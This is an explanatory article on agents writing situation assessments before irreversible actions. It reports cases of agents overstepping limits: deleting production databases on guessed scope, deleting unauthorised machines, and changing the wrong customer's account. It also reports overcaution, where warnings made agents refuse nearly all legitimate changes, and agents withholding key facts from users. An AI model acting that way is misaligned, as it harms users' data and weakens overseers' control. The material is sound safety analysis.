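# Written situation assessments before AI agents take consequential actions

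## What is a written situation assessment, and why ask an agent for one?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system, and using each result to choose the next call. A written situation assessment is a short statement that an agent writes before taking an action that would be hard to undo. It lists what the agent has observed, what it still doesn't know, and what it is assuming. People now let agents delete data and change live systems, often with nobody watching each step. In several accidents reported in 2026, the agent was wrong about where it was working or what its command would affect.

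### Two databases lost in 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers try out changes. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud host Railway. It looked for an API token (a digital key that lets one program send instructions to another), found one in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that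 it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production data, which paying customers were using, and the volume's own backups.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It had neither checked whether production used the same volume nor read Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account leans heavily on this self-diagnosis. The caution is fair, but Abdelwahab, who gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed the token, the command and the production volume. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on the Monday, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). By then the rental firms had spent a weekend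 rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails.

Three months later another agent made a similar mistake in a less obvious way. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal web project and let it repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that plans and applies such changes. To plan a change, the version of Prisma at the time could replay all the project's past database changes in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wiped at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. *Incident 1676* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, records that Prisma dropped all 22 tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report based on the developer's Reddit post, lists nearly 130 catalogue entries among the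 losses, along with users and reviews. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the lost data.

Here too, a quick comparison of the address in the command with the one the live site used would have exposed the error. Prisma's documentation already warned against using one address for both databases, as Madden (2026) pointed out on behalf of the tool's maker in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*.

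### What an agent can see

An agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a text containing the user's request, any standing instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

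The agent's knowledge of a particular system has to come from that text. Its training helps it guess how such systems usually work, but it doesn't know what is in a file it hasn't opened or a setting it hasn't queried. What it did read may be out of date, because other people and programs change the same system. Names can also mislead it. An API token doesn't show what it permits, and a volume's identifier doesn't show which services depend on it. Abdelwahab partly attributed the April loss to this problem: a person knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the host's interface treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't understand the difference or misunderstands it.

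When an agent misunderstands its situation, the mistake usually does little harm. An agent that opens the wrong file can keep reading and find the right one. The mistake matters more before a consequential action, which is a tool call that changes something outside the conversation and is hard or impossible to undo. Deleting a volume, sending a payment, and emailing customers can all be consequential actions.

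Whether a call is consequential depends on the system it reaches as much as on the command. Until April, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since given both routes the 48-hour window, so a command that was irreversible in April can now be undone within 48 hours. The July command, `prisma migrate diff`, was harder to recognize as destructive because "diff" ordinarily means a harmless comparison. An agent told to write an assessment before any destructive action would first have had to notice that this command was destructive.

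### A sample assessment

If the April agent had been under such orders and had stopped before the delete command, its assessment might have looked like the one below. The details are invented but follow the case closely.

| Entry | Content | Observation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | The staging service cannot log in. | The service's log shows a credential error from the last run. |
| Known fact | The staging configuration names this volume. | The agent opened the configuration file and found the volume's identifier. |
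| Known fact | The user has not asked for any deletion. | The agent reread the user's request. |
| Unknown | Does production also use this volume? | None yet. A query to the host could answer it. |
| Unknown | Does a copy of the data exist outside the volume? | None yet. The host or the user could answer it. |
| Assumption | The token can change only the staging environment. | None. The agent found the token in an unrelated file. |
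| Can the act be undone? | No, as far as the agent can tell. | The host's documentation describes no undo for this call and warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. |

A known fact is a claim that the agent's observations show to be true. An unknown is a question that bears on the action and that those observations leave open. An assumption is a claim the agent relies on even though its observations haven't settled it. An unknown becomes an assumption when the agent acts as if it knew the answer. For example, the agent may not know whether production uses a volume. If it goes ahead as if the answer were no, it is assuming that production doesn't use the volume.

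The hard part of writing an assessment is stating a known fact no more broadly than the observation allows. On 13 July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied a table in his production database during local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Bruno Lemos* page, the project's setting for the test database pointed to the live one, and the agent's cleanup after the tests ran on that live database. An agent in that position could write "this is the test database" and cite the setting as its evidence. But the setting shows only that the project labels this address as the test database. Whether the label is right is still unknown, and how much an agent must investigate such unknowns before acting is a separate question.

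### How it differs from a plan, private reasoning, a request or an apology

A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take. "Delete the volume, create a new one, restart the service" is a sensible plan if the volume belongs only to staging, but it is disastrous otherwise, and a reader can't tell from the plan which is the case.

A situation assessment differs from a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action, because it has fixed entries and is written for a reader. A chain of thought has no required contents, so the model may work out the exact syntax of a delete command without mentioning what the command will delete. The user may also never see that text.

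When an agent requests approval, it hands the decision to someone else. Asking "May I delete this volume?" is better than not asking, but the person asked may know less about the volume than the agent does. An agent can attach a written assessment to its request, or write one and proceed without asking.

The apology is close in content to a situation assessment. The April agent's "confession" named the missing checks almost line by line. But the agent wrote it after the loss, when it knew the outcome and had been asked for its reasons. The model's ability to list the checks afterwards suggests it had the general knowledge to list them beforehand, but the confession is poor evidence of what went into the decision.

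### Belief state, and three ways to be right

Behind any assessment lies the agent's belief state, a summary of what it takes to be true of its surroundings and how sure it is. In theory this is a probability distribution: a list of the ways the world might be, with a probability for each, which the agent revises after every observation. Take two possibilities, that the volume serves staging alone or that production shares it, and let the agent start at 80% and 20%. It then asks the host which services use the volume, and the answer lists only the staging service. If the volume really serves staging alone, the list would always look like that. If production shares it, suppose the list would leave production out one time in twenty. The revised probability of "staging alone" is then

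0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.988.

One query has cut the chance of hitting production from one in five to about one in eighty. An observation that the agent would make in either case, such as that its task is in the staging environment, does not change the odds, however reassuring it may feel. The figures are made up, and a language model keeps no such table that anyone can open and read. Its belief state, so far as it has one, lies in the text before it and in the numerical activity inside the network. An assessment is an attempt to put the relevant part of that state into words.

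Such an attempt can separately succeed or fail at being accurate, faithful and calibrated. It is accurate if its claims are true, and faithful if it matches what the model takes to be true and uses in choosing its action. If the April agent had written "this volume serves staging only" and deleted the volume for that reason, the assessment would have been faithful but wrong. An assessment can also be accurate but unfaithful, as when an agent lists only true statements and then acts on something it left out. An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, the claims it calls 90% certain turn out true about nine times in ten, which can only be judged over many assessments.

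A similar, older idea comes from the study of pilots and air traffic controllers. Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, describes situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Governing the Transition to Action* draws on that model to set out ten requirements for AI systems that support decisions in safety-critical work.

### The case for the step, and the case against

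The main hope is that writing the assessment will prompt the agent to check its facts. An agent that has to name an observation for each fact will find that it has none for some of them, and it can often get a missing observation with one tool call. In the sample, the third column would have been blank for the facts that the April agent guessed.

The other hope is that an assessment will help the overseer, meaning a person, program or second model that reviews the agent's work and can stop it. A command alone gives an overseer little information to judge it by. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which a user had authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. An assessment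 would have had to list the swap as an assumption, and an overseer could have caught it quickly.

OpenAI also has some evidence that reading an agent's written reasoning helps a reviewer. In its tests, a second model that read the agent's chain of thought detected misbehaviour substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. In tests of destructive actions, misbehaviour was much easier to detect from GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than from the previous model's, because GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. On some other tests, though, its reasoning revealed less than the previous model's. All of these tests covered free-form reasoning rather than written situation assessments.

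However, written assessments take time. The agent has to write each one and may need further calls to support it, and an agent that stops too readily is less useful. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault and tests for them. It also trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work even without the extra cautious instructions that earlier models had needed, which suggests that developers could train careful behaviour directly instead of asking for written assessments. Newer models seem to be improving. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

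A more serious worry is that an agent could fill in every row of the template and then do what it was going to do anyway, since language models are very good at producing text that fits a template. The April agent already had written rules against guessing and against destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent calls. Madden goes further and argues that these losses are failures of tools, and that the cure is to remove the dangerous command. He is promoting a product that does so, but Railway's 48-hour window supports his point, because with it in place the April deletion would have been recoverable whatever the agent had written. Even so, Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has a database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command it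 chooses.

Some errors would also not show up in an honest assessment. In July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that most often the model had tried to point the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. The model may have understood the state of the machine correctly and made its mistake in writing the command.

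A tidy assessment can also reassure an overseer who should be worried. In the Lemos case, an overseer who read "target: test database, as named in the project's settings" would have seen a specific claim with a source, and might well have approved the command faster than if the agent had written nothing.

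## What must an agent settle before it acts, and what should it do about an unknown?

Most of what an agent doesn't know about a live system has no bearing on its next action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for identifying the unknowns that do. The rule starts from presupposition, the linguists' term for what a sentence takes for granted. Someone who says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one such reservation exists. A human listener usually accepts this unless something contradicts it, and for an agent the contradiction can come from a tool result.

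### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues call an act licensed when the agent has dealt with every claim behind it in one of three ways:

a is licensed ⇔ for every claim φ in Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

Here a is the act, u is the user's instruction and Π(u) is the set of claims the act relies on. The agent's evidence, σ, is the set of all states of the world that could have produced what it has observed. A claim φ is settled (σ ⊆ φ) if it holds in all of those states, as when a search that lists all matches returns a single reservation. It is resolved (φ ∈ Q ∩ V) if the agent has put it to the user as an open question (Q) and the user, before the act, has either decided it in the act's favour or explicitly authorized the act as it stands (V). The third option is to disclose the claim (φ ∈ D), which means telling the user about it while the act can still be undone.

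Approval alone does not resolve a claim. If an agent asks "May I delete this volume?" without mentioning that production might use it, a user who says yes has not decided anything about production.

Suppose a search for Sophia Silva returns one reservation and the line `total_matches: 2`. Two reservations match, so the agent isn't justified in cancelling the one it can see. It can open the second reservation to see how the two differ, or ask the user right away. Claude Opus 5.5, given this case, read both records, listed the route, date and fare of each, and asked which one to cancel. The user's answer would settle which reservation they meant. If cancellations were reversible, the agent could instead cancel one reservation and then tell the user that a second one matches.

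Now suppose the search tool returns only the first match and gives no count. The agent would see the same result whether there was one reservation or two, so the claim that there is only one is open, even if it is true. An agent with such a tool would have to ask every time. American law expects something similar of human agents. Under the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of agency law, which Zhao and colleagues cite, an agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act.

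The formula can be applied only once the claims have been listed, and in some accidents, such as the July one with Prisma, listing them is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues tested only two kinds of claim, that one record fits a description and that a record is empty. They didn't test others, such as who owns a record or who has authority over it, and the PocketOS deletion was partly an issue of authority.

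### What a written check cannot supply

Some unknowns are out of the agent's reach. Take one world with a single matching record and another with two, and suppose that every lookup open to the agent returns the same results in both. The agent starts from the same text in each world, so its first move has the same probabilities in each. The result of that move is also the same, hence the next move, and so on until the agent either acts or asks something. Let α₁ be the probability that it acts before asking when there is one record, and α₂ the same probability when there are two. Then

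α₁ = α₂

whatever the model and whatever its prompt. If the lookups differ slightly between the worlds, α₁ and α₂ can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts. That is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any group of transcripts.

The same reasoning limits any check added to the agent, such as a line in its prompt, a gate in front of the tool call or a second model that reads the transcript. If the check makes the agent act less often when there are two records, it has exactly the same effect when there is one. For example, a check might lower the agent's cancellation rate from 80% to 30%, but it would do so in both worlds, blocking good cancellations at the same rate as bad ones.

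A written assessment is a check of this kind. It may draw the agent's attention to a count it has already seen, or get it to run a lookup it would have skipped, and either can help if the lookups distinguish the two worlds. If they don't, careful writing can't supply the missing evidence, but the assessment can still help by prompting the agent to ask a question, since the bound applies only before the first question.

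### How agents behaved when two records matched

Zhao and colleagues ran 16 short tasks from 14 domains. Each task gave the agent a search tool, a tool for opening a record by its identifier, and one irreversible action, such as cancelling. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. The team varied how many records fit the description and how much the search revealed about them, and ran each agent 80 times per condition. Nobody played the user, so a run ended at the agent's first message. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent took the action.

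| What the search returned | Claim that one record fits | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | Settled | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches, no warning | Open | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | Open | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | Open | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
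| First of two, with a count of two | Refuted | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | Refuted | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted far more often after seeing a count of matching records than after seeing a full list, though both showed that two records fit. Much depended on whether the agent then opened the second record. The earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened it and in 74% of the others. Some of that gap may come from general caution, since each agent chose whether to open the record. But among runs of the same agent on the same task, the rate of acting was still about 48 percentage points lower when the agent had opened it.

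When the researchers asked these agents in separate runs how many records matched, most gave the right number. Most of those that did still acted in at least a quarter of the runs with a count. Qwen3 Coder Next reported two records 99% of the time and acted 95% of the time. Several models cited the count in their reasoning and then acted anyway.

More reasoning changed this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, it opened the second record in 8%, 79% and 95% of runs, and it acted when two records matched in 95%, 14% and 3%. It still acted almost every time when only one record matched, so the extra reasoning made it more selective and not just more hesitant.

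When the search gave the number of matching records, the three newest models opened every one and never acted when there were two. When it hid the second record without warning, they acted about as often as when only one existed, and they had no way to do better. When the results included a note that other records might match, the models stopped and asked in most runs. But they stopped just as often when only one record existed, because the lookup gave them no way to tell the two cases apart. In those one-record runs, Claude Opus 5.5 acted 4% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 13% and GPT-6 Astra 6%.

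The study's closest equivalent to an instruction to take stock was an extra line in the system prompt telling the agent to report and ask whenever several records fit, none fit, or a record contradicted the user. When a count was shown, the line reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. However, 16 of the 36 agents also stopped acting on most requests that had only one matching record. The line was most useful to the agents that responded by looking at the records. Seven agents became properly selective, and six of those opened the second record in at least 65% of runs.

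Agents seldom told the user that another record also matched. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a reversible version of the action and a tool for restoring the record, and several that had held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a count of two matches, and 11 of those mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it more often when the action was irreversible, in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but did so after the cancellation had gone through.

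A second set of tasks concerns the effect of stating an assumption. In one, the user asked the agent to delete a folder whose record showed one item inside. When the user added "It is empty", the 27 agents that reliably acted on true claims went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about the contents. A similar sentence had the opposite effect in the reservation tasks. Adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among 18 agents, although the search had counted two reservations. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs without such a sentence and in 5% with one.

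Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents test a claim against the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records without checking. If agents treat their own sentences the same way, it is dangerous to allow "no other record matches" in an assessment without a supporting observation, because the agent could then skip the search that the line was meant to prompt. The claims in this experiment came from the user, so it is only a guess that the same holds for what agents write themselves.

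### Two customers with the same name

The same problem caused errors in tau-bench, a more lifelike benchmark in which agents handle customer service conversations. Its retail shop has a tool that finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks, and the model DeepSeek V3.2 played the customer who made the request. When the added customer came first in the shop's records, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. When the added customer came second, the earlier agents never made this mistake, because the tool happened to return the right customer.

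Written warnings worked badly here. In one variant, the tool's result included a note that other customers might match, and the shop's policy said that such a result did not identify anyone. The two newest models avoided wrong changes only by making no changes at all. On tasks where only one customer had the name, the same wording reduced their completed tasks from 67 out of 80 to 2.

Changing the tool worked better. When the tool returned every match, wrong changes fell to about 5% of conversations, but agents read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and passed on private details of the other customer in 30% to 39%. The team then built a lookup that required a street address and returned an account only if the street matched. This lookup ruled out wrong changes by design, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The simulated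 customer always knew the street and told the truth. A real shop would also need to verify who is asking, because anyone who knows someone's street could pass the check.

A question helps only if the answer can distinguish between the possible customers. The two newest models made 14 wrong changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten came after a reply that would have fitted either customer, and four came after the agent called the account verified and was told to carry on with it.

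Real lookup tools often hide some matches, but rarely when there are only two. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Of the tools that cap the number of results and don't come from benchmarks, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed. Usually the underlying service had reported that there were more, but the tool wrapped around it dropped that information. Nearly all of these tools returned at least ten records, enough to show both reservations for Sophia Silva.

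### Looking before asking

*AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agent behavior, lists the ways an agent can respond to missing information. It can ask and wait, or ask while it carries on. It can also go ahead without asking, with or without flagging its assumptions, or silently leave out the part of the work that depends on the answer. Before doing any of these, an agent can often look for the answer itself.

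*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes looking as a kind of epistemic action, a term from cognitive science for an act that improves the basis for a later choice. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its far side is an epistemic action, while twisting one layer is a pragmatic action because it changes the puzzle. The article presents an argument and no experiments, but its division of epistemic actions into acquiring, transforming and probing is a useful list of things to try. An agent acquires evidence when it opens the second reservation, transforms evidence it already has when it compares two database addresses, and probes when it runs a risky command on a disposable copy to see what the command does.

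For choosing among these, Liu and colleagues use the standard value-of-information rule from decision theory. The agent picks the epistemic action e that maximizes

E[V(Iₑ) | I, e] − c(e)

where I is its present evidence, Iₑ its evidence after e, V the expected value of the decision it will then make, and c(e) the cost of e. Deciding at once is one of the options, and it costs nothing.

In the earlier storage volume example, the agent thinks it 80% likely that only staging uses the volume, and the host's list of services would miss a production service one time in twenty. Suppose a correct deletion is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −50, and leaving the volume alone is worth 0. Deleting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2, so leaving the volume alone is better. If the agent first queries the host and deletes only when the list shows only staging, the chance of a wrong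 deletion drops to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the plan is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.3. The query is worthwhile if running it reduces that value by less than 0.3. But if a wrong deletion is worth −100, the plan is worth −0.2, and even a list that shows only staging does not justify deleting. The agent then needs a more reliable check or an answer from the user.

The value-of-information rule can conflict with the look-or-ask standard, which requires the agent to look or ask however small the chance of a second record. The value-of-information rule lets the agent skip a check when the likely benefit doesn't justify the effort. But it needs sensible probabilities, and a model that is wrong about its situation may well be wrong about those too. For irreversible actions, the look-or-ask standard seems the better default, at least when a lookup can easily settle the matter. Without such a lookup,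 the agent may have to ask many questions about remote possibilities, and the remedy is a better tool. Liu and colleagues make the related point that the value-of-information rule can only rank the actions available to the agent, so it will never select a lookup that nobody has built.

### What asking gains

Only the user knows some things, above all what they want. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the prompt for the model that decides whether to ask allows one short question about the user's intent and forbids questions about anything the agent could fetch with a tool. By default, models tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which ten language models all asked for clarification less than they should have, and the problem worsened as conversations went on. It also describes earlier work in which agents made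 up missing inputs for a tool call instead of requesting them.

Agents can do much better work if they ask about unknowns before they start. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 software tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question the client before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and a second copy checked its replies. As the coding agent, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software on 6% of tasks without questions, 49% with questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash managed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions.

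Li and colleagues also had each coding agent state, in a separate run from the same conversation, what the client wanted on particular points. These statements resemble a written assessment, though the agents did not use them in their work. Across nine models, requirements that the agent stated correctly passed their tests 86% to 91% of the time, while those it misstated passed 34% to 68% of the time, so the statements helped predict which parts of the software would fail. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agent misstated it 3% to 6% of the time.

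Gains depend on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) of each one ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, which are the programs that run the loop around a model. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to the original constraints, even where the instructions had omitted them.

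Nobody, real or simulated, answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same model and harness's average result on the task with complete instructions. They kept the actual results of the other runs. This method assumes that an answer supplies all the missing information. They estimated the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in the same way, so those estimates leave out the tokens an agent used before it asked. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs and used about 107,000 tokens.

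| Gap in the instructions | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with answers | Estimated change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% | +1,600 |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | +17,800 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | −7,700 |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% | −600 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% | −3,300 |
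| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% | −5,000 |

An agent can notice a missing goal because it can't tell what to produce, and it asks about the goal in almost a third of runs. Answers would then increase token use, probably because the agent would finish work it had left undone. Clear context, by contrast, should save tokens that agents now use to compare possible sources.

The last row is the worrying one for consequential actions. Without the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke an unstated constraint every time. They asked in fewer than one run in twenty. They had no sign that anything was missing, much as there was no sign of the second customer in the retail shop. A template that always includes the question "What am I not allowed to touch here?" might reveal such gaps, but AM-Bench did not test one. Changing the harness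 could also help. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

### Fewer and better questions

An agent that asks about everything soon annoys its users, and its extra questions may achieve nothing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, to ask questions on behalf of a coding agent before the agent started on an incomplete bug report. They trained it on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports. The reward gave equal weight to whether the report left the questions unanswered, whether they were specific to that report, whether the user could plausibly answer them, and whether they concerned the kind of information that most affected success in earlier tests.

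GPT-5 simulated the user in the evaluation and answered questions using the complete report. On 250 reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any questions and 41.6% with the complete report. It fixed 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three bugs, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for asking questions the user could answer, success dropped to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. A user can copy out an error message but usually can't say in what order the software's internal components ran. Real users will sometimes know more and sometimes less than the simulated user, which had exactly the information in the original report.

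Another test of a question is whether its answer would change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to programming. Its method collects candidate questions, discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers, and writes two plausible answers to each of the rest. A model then writes three programs for each answer, and the method runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer agree on an output and most programs for the other agree on a different output.

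CONTRA led agents to ask more of the right questions without making them ask at random. The benchmark had 419 incomplete programming tasks, 80 complete ones and a list of questions an agent should ask. Given a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked few questions; 59% of them were on the list, but they covered only 15% of it. With CONTRA, 50% were on the list and they covered 37% of it. Averaged over four models, CONTRA scored 41% on F1, which combines these two measures, against 27% for the best rival method, because it removed needless questions and found more of the right ones. The benchmark supplied the answers, so no person took part, and the scores don't measure whether the final programs were better.

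Before deleting a volume, an agent can write down what it would do under each assumption about an unknown, since it can't try the deletion both ways and compare the results. In the April accident, the agent should have stopped if production used the volume, and might have gone ahead if only staging used it. When the answer would change the agent's action in this way, the agent should look it up or ask. If it would do the same thing either way, it can leave the unknown in the assessment and proceed.

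### Going ahead on a stated assumption

An agent can label something as an assumption and then do nothing about it. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned written engineering briefs into specifications for software that works out the best shape for a structure. It marked which values came from the brief and which it had assumed. In one version of the system, it could ask only about values it had marked as assumed. This eliminated needless questions on complete briefs, but the agent also failed to ask about some of the assumptions it had marked, and three specifications that would have been right came out wrong.

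The marks were also a weak sign of error. In one version of the system, the agent's notes mentioned an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. Requiring the agent to ask the user about every assumption would therefore catch most of the errors but lead to many unnecessary questions. Nobody has yet tested such a rule in that system.

The program running an agent can decide when the agent must ask for clarification. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent write two numbers at every step, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete it thinks the request is. If the second number reaches a set threshold, the program replaces the agent's action with a request for clarification. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which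 lacked necessary details. In the household tasks, the average F1 for asking in the right cases was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. The method still depends on the agent noticing that something is missing, so it would do little about constraints that nobody mentioned.

A stated assumption is enough when the action is reversible and the user hears about it in time to object, but it is not enough before a permanent deletion. Writing "assumption: production does not use this volume" above the delete command would not have saved PocketOS's data unless someone had read the line and answered before the command ran.

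Even when work is reversible, delay makes a wrong assumption harder to correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers coding agents that receive a series of requests, each building on the one before. The agents reported faulty work as complete and then built on it, which made the next request fail far more often. Work repaired in time was as reliable a base as work that had been right from the start. False alarms did little damage. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were told that correct work was wrong, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working, and rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points.

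## Do agents act better when they write about the situation first?

Writing first has helped agents a great deal in some tests and hurt them in others. It seems to help most when the agent has to work out the current state from several observations, and when the text also says what to do about it. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents act better after filling in an assessment like the PocketOS sample. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that let agents reason in writing before they act, or prevent them from doing so.

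### ReAct and the "think" tool

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let a language model write "thoughts" as well as take ordinary actions. A thought was text that changed nothing in the outside world but that the model could see in later steps. They gave Google's model PaLM-540B a few worked examples, either with thoughts or with the thoughts removed. In ALFWorld, a text game, the agent does chores in a simulated household, such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. With the best set of examples, it succeeded in 71% of 134 games with thoughts and 45% without them. Agents without thoughts lost track of the state of the household or failed to break the goal into steps. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without.

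In another version, the thoughts covered only the state of the household and what remained to be done. They didn't break down the goal or use common sense to guess where an object might be. The success rate was then 53% at best, so describing the situation alone helped much less than reasoning about it.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation for its gains. It traces them to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance.

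In March 2025 Anthropic described a "think" tool, which only adds the model's text to the log. In the tau-bench customer service tests, the tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on retail tasks from 78.3% to 81.2%. On the harder airline tasks, the tool combined with a specially written prompt raised the rate from 37.0% to 57.0%. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, a similar tool improved results by 1.6% on average.

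The airline prompt, printed in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new 'think tool' lets Claude take notes to solve complex problems*, has Claude write something close to a situation assessment before any action. Claude lists the rules that apply, checks whether it has the information it needs, reviews the tool results, and checks that the action follows the rules. In the flight cancellation example, it notes that it still needs the customer and reservation IDs, and checks whether the booking is less than 24 hours old and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Some of the gain may come from this advice about airline bookings, because none of the four setups Anthropic compared included the advice without the tool.

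Anthropic later added a note to its post recommending extended thinking, the model's built-in reasoning, over a separate think tool in most cases, because the built-in reasoning has improved. A scratchpad can still help inside a larger system. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing the scratchpad from a system that solves abstract puzzles cut its success rate from 57.5% to 51.75%, but also cut its cost by 32%.

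### When writing first does harm

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that had to use a think tool before every step in three customer service settings. Success rates fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 50.7% to 42.0%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 44.0% to 52.0%.

The researchers traced part of the damage to agents that didn't share important facts. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. Without the think tool, GPT-4o mentioned this and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, it wrote private notes about the request and asked why the customer wanted to cancel, but it never mentioned the restriction, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

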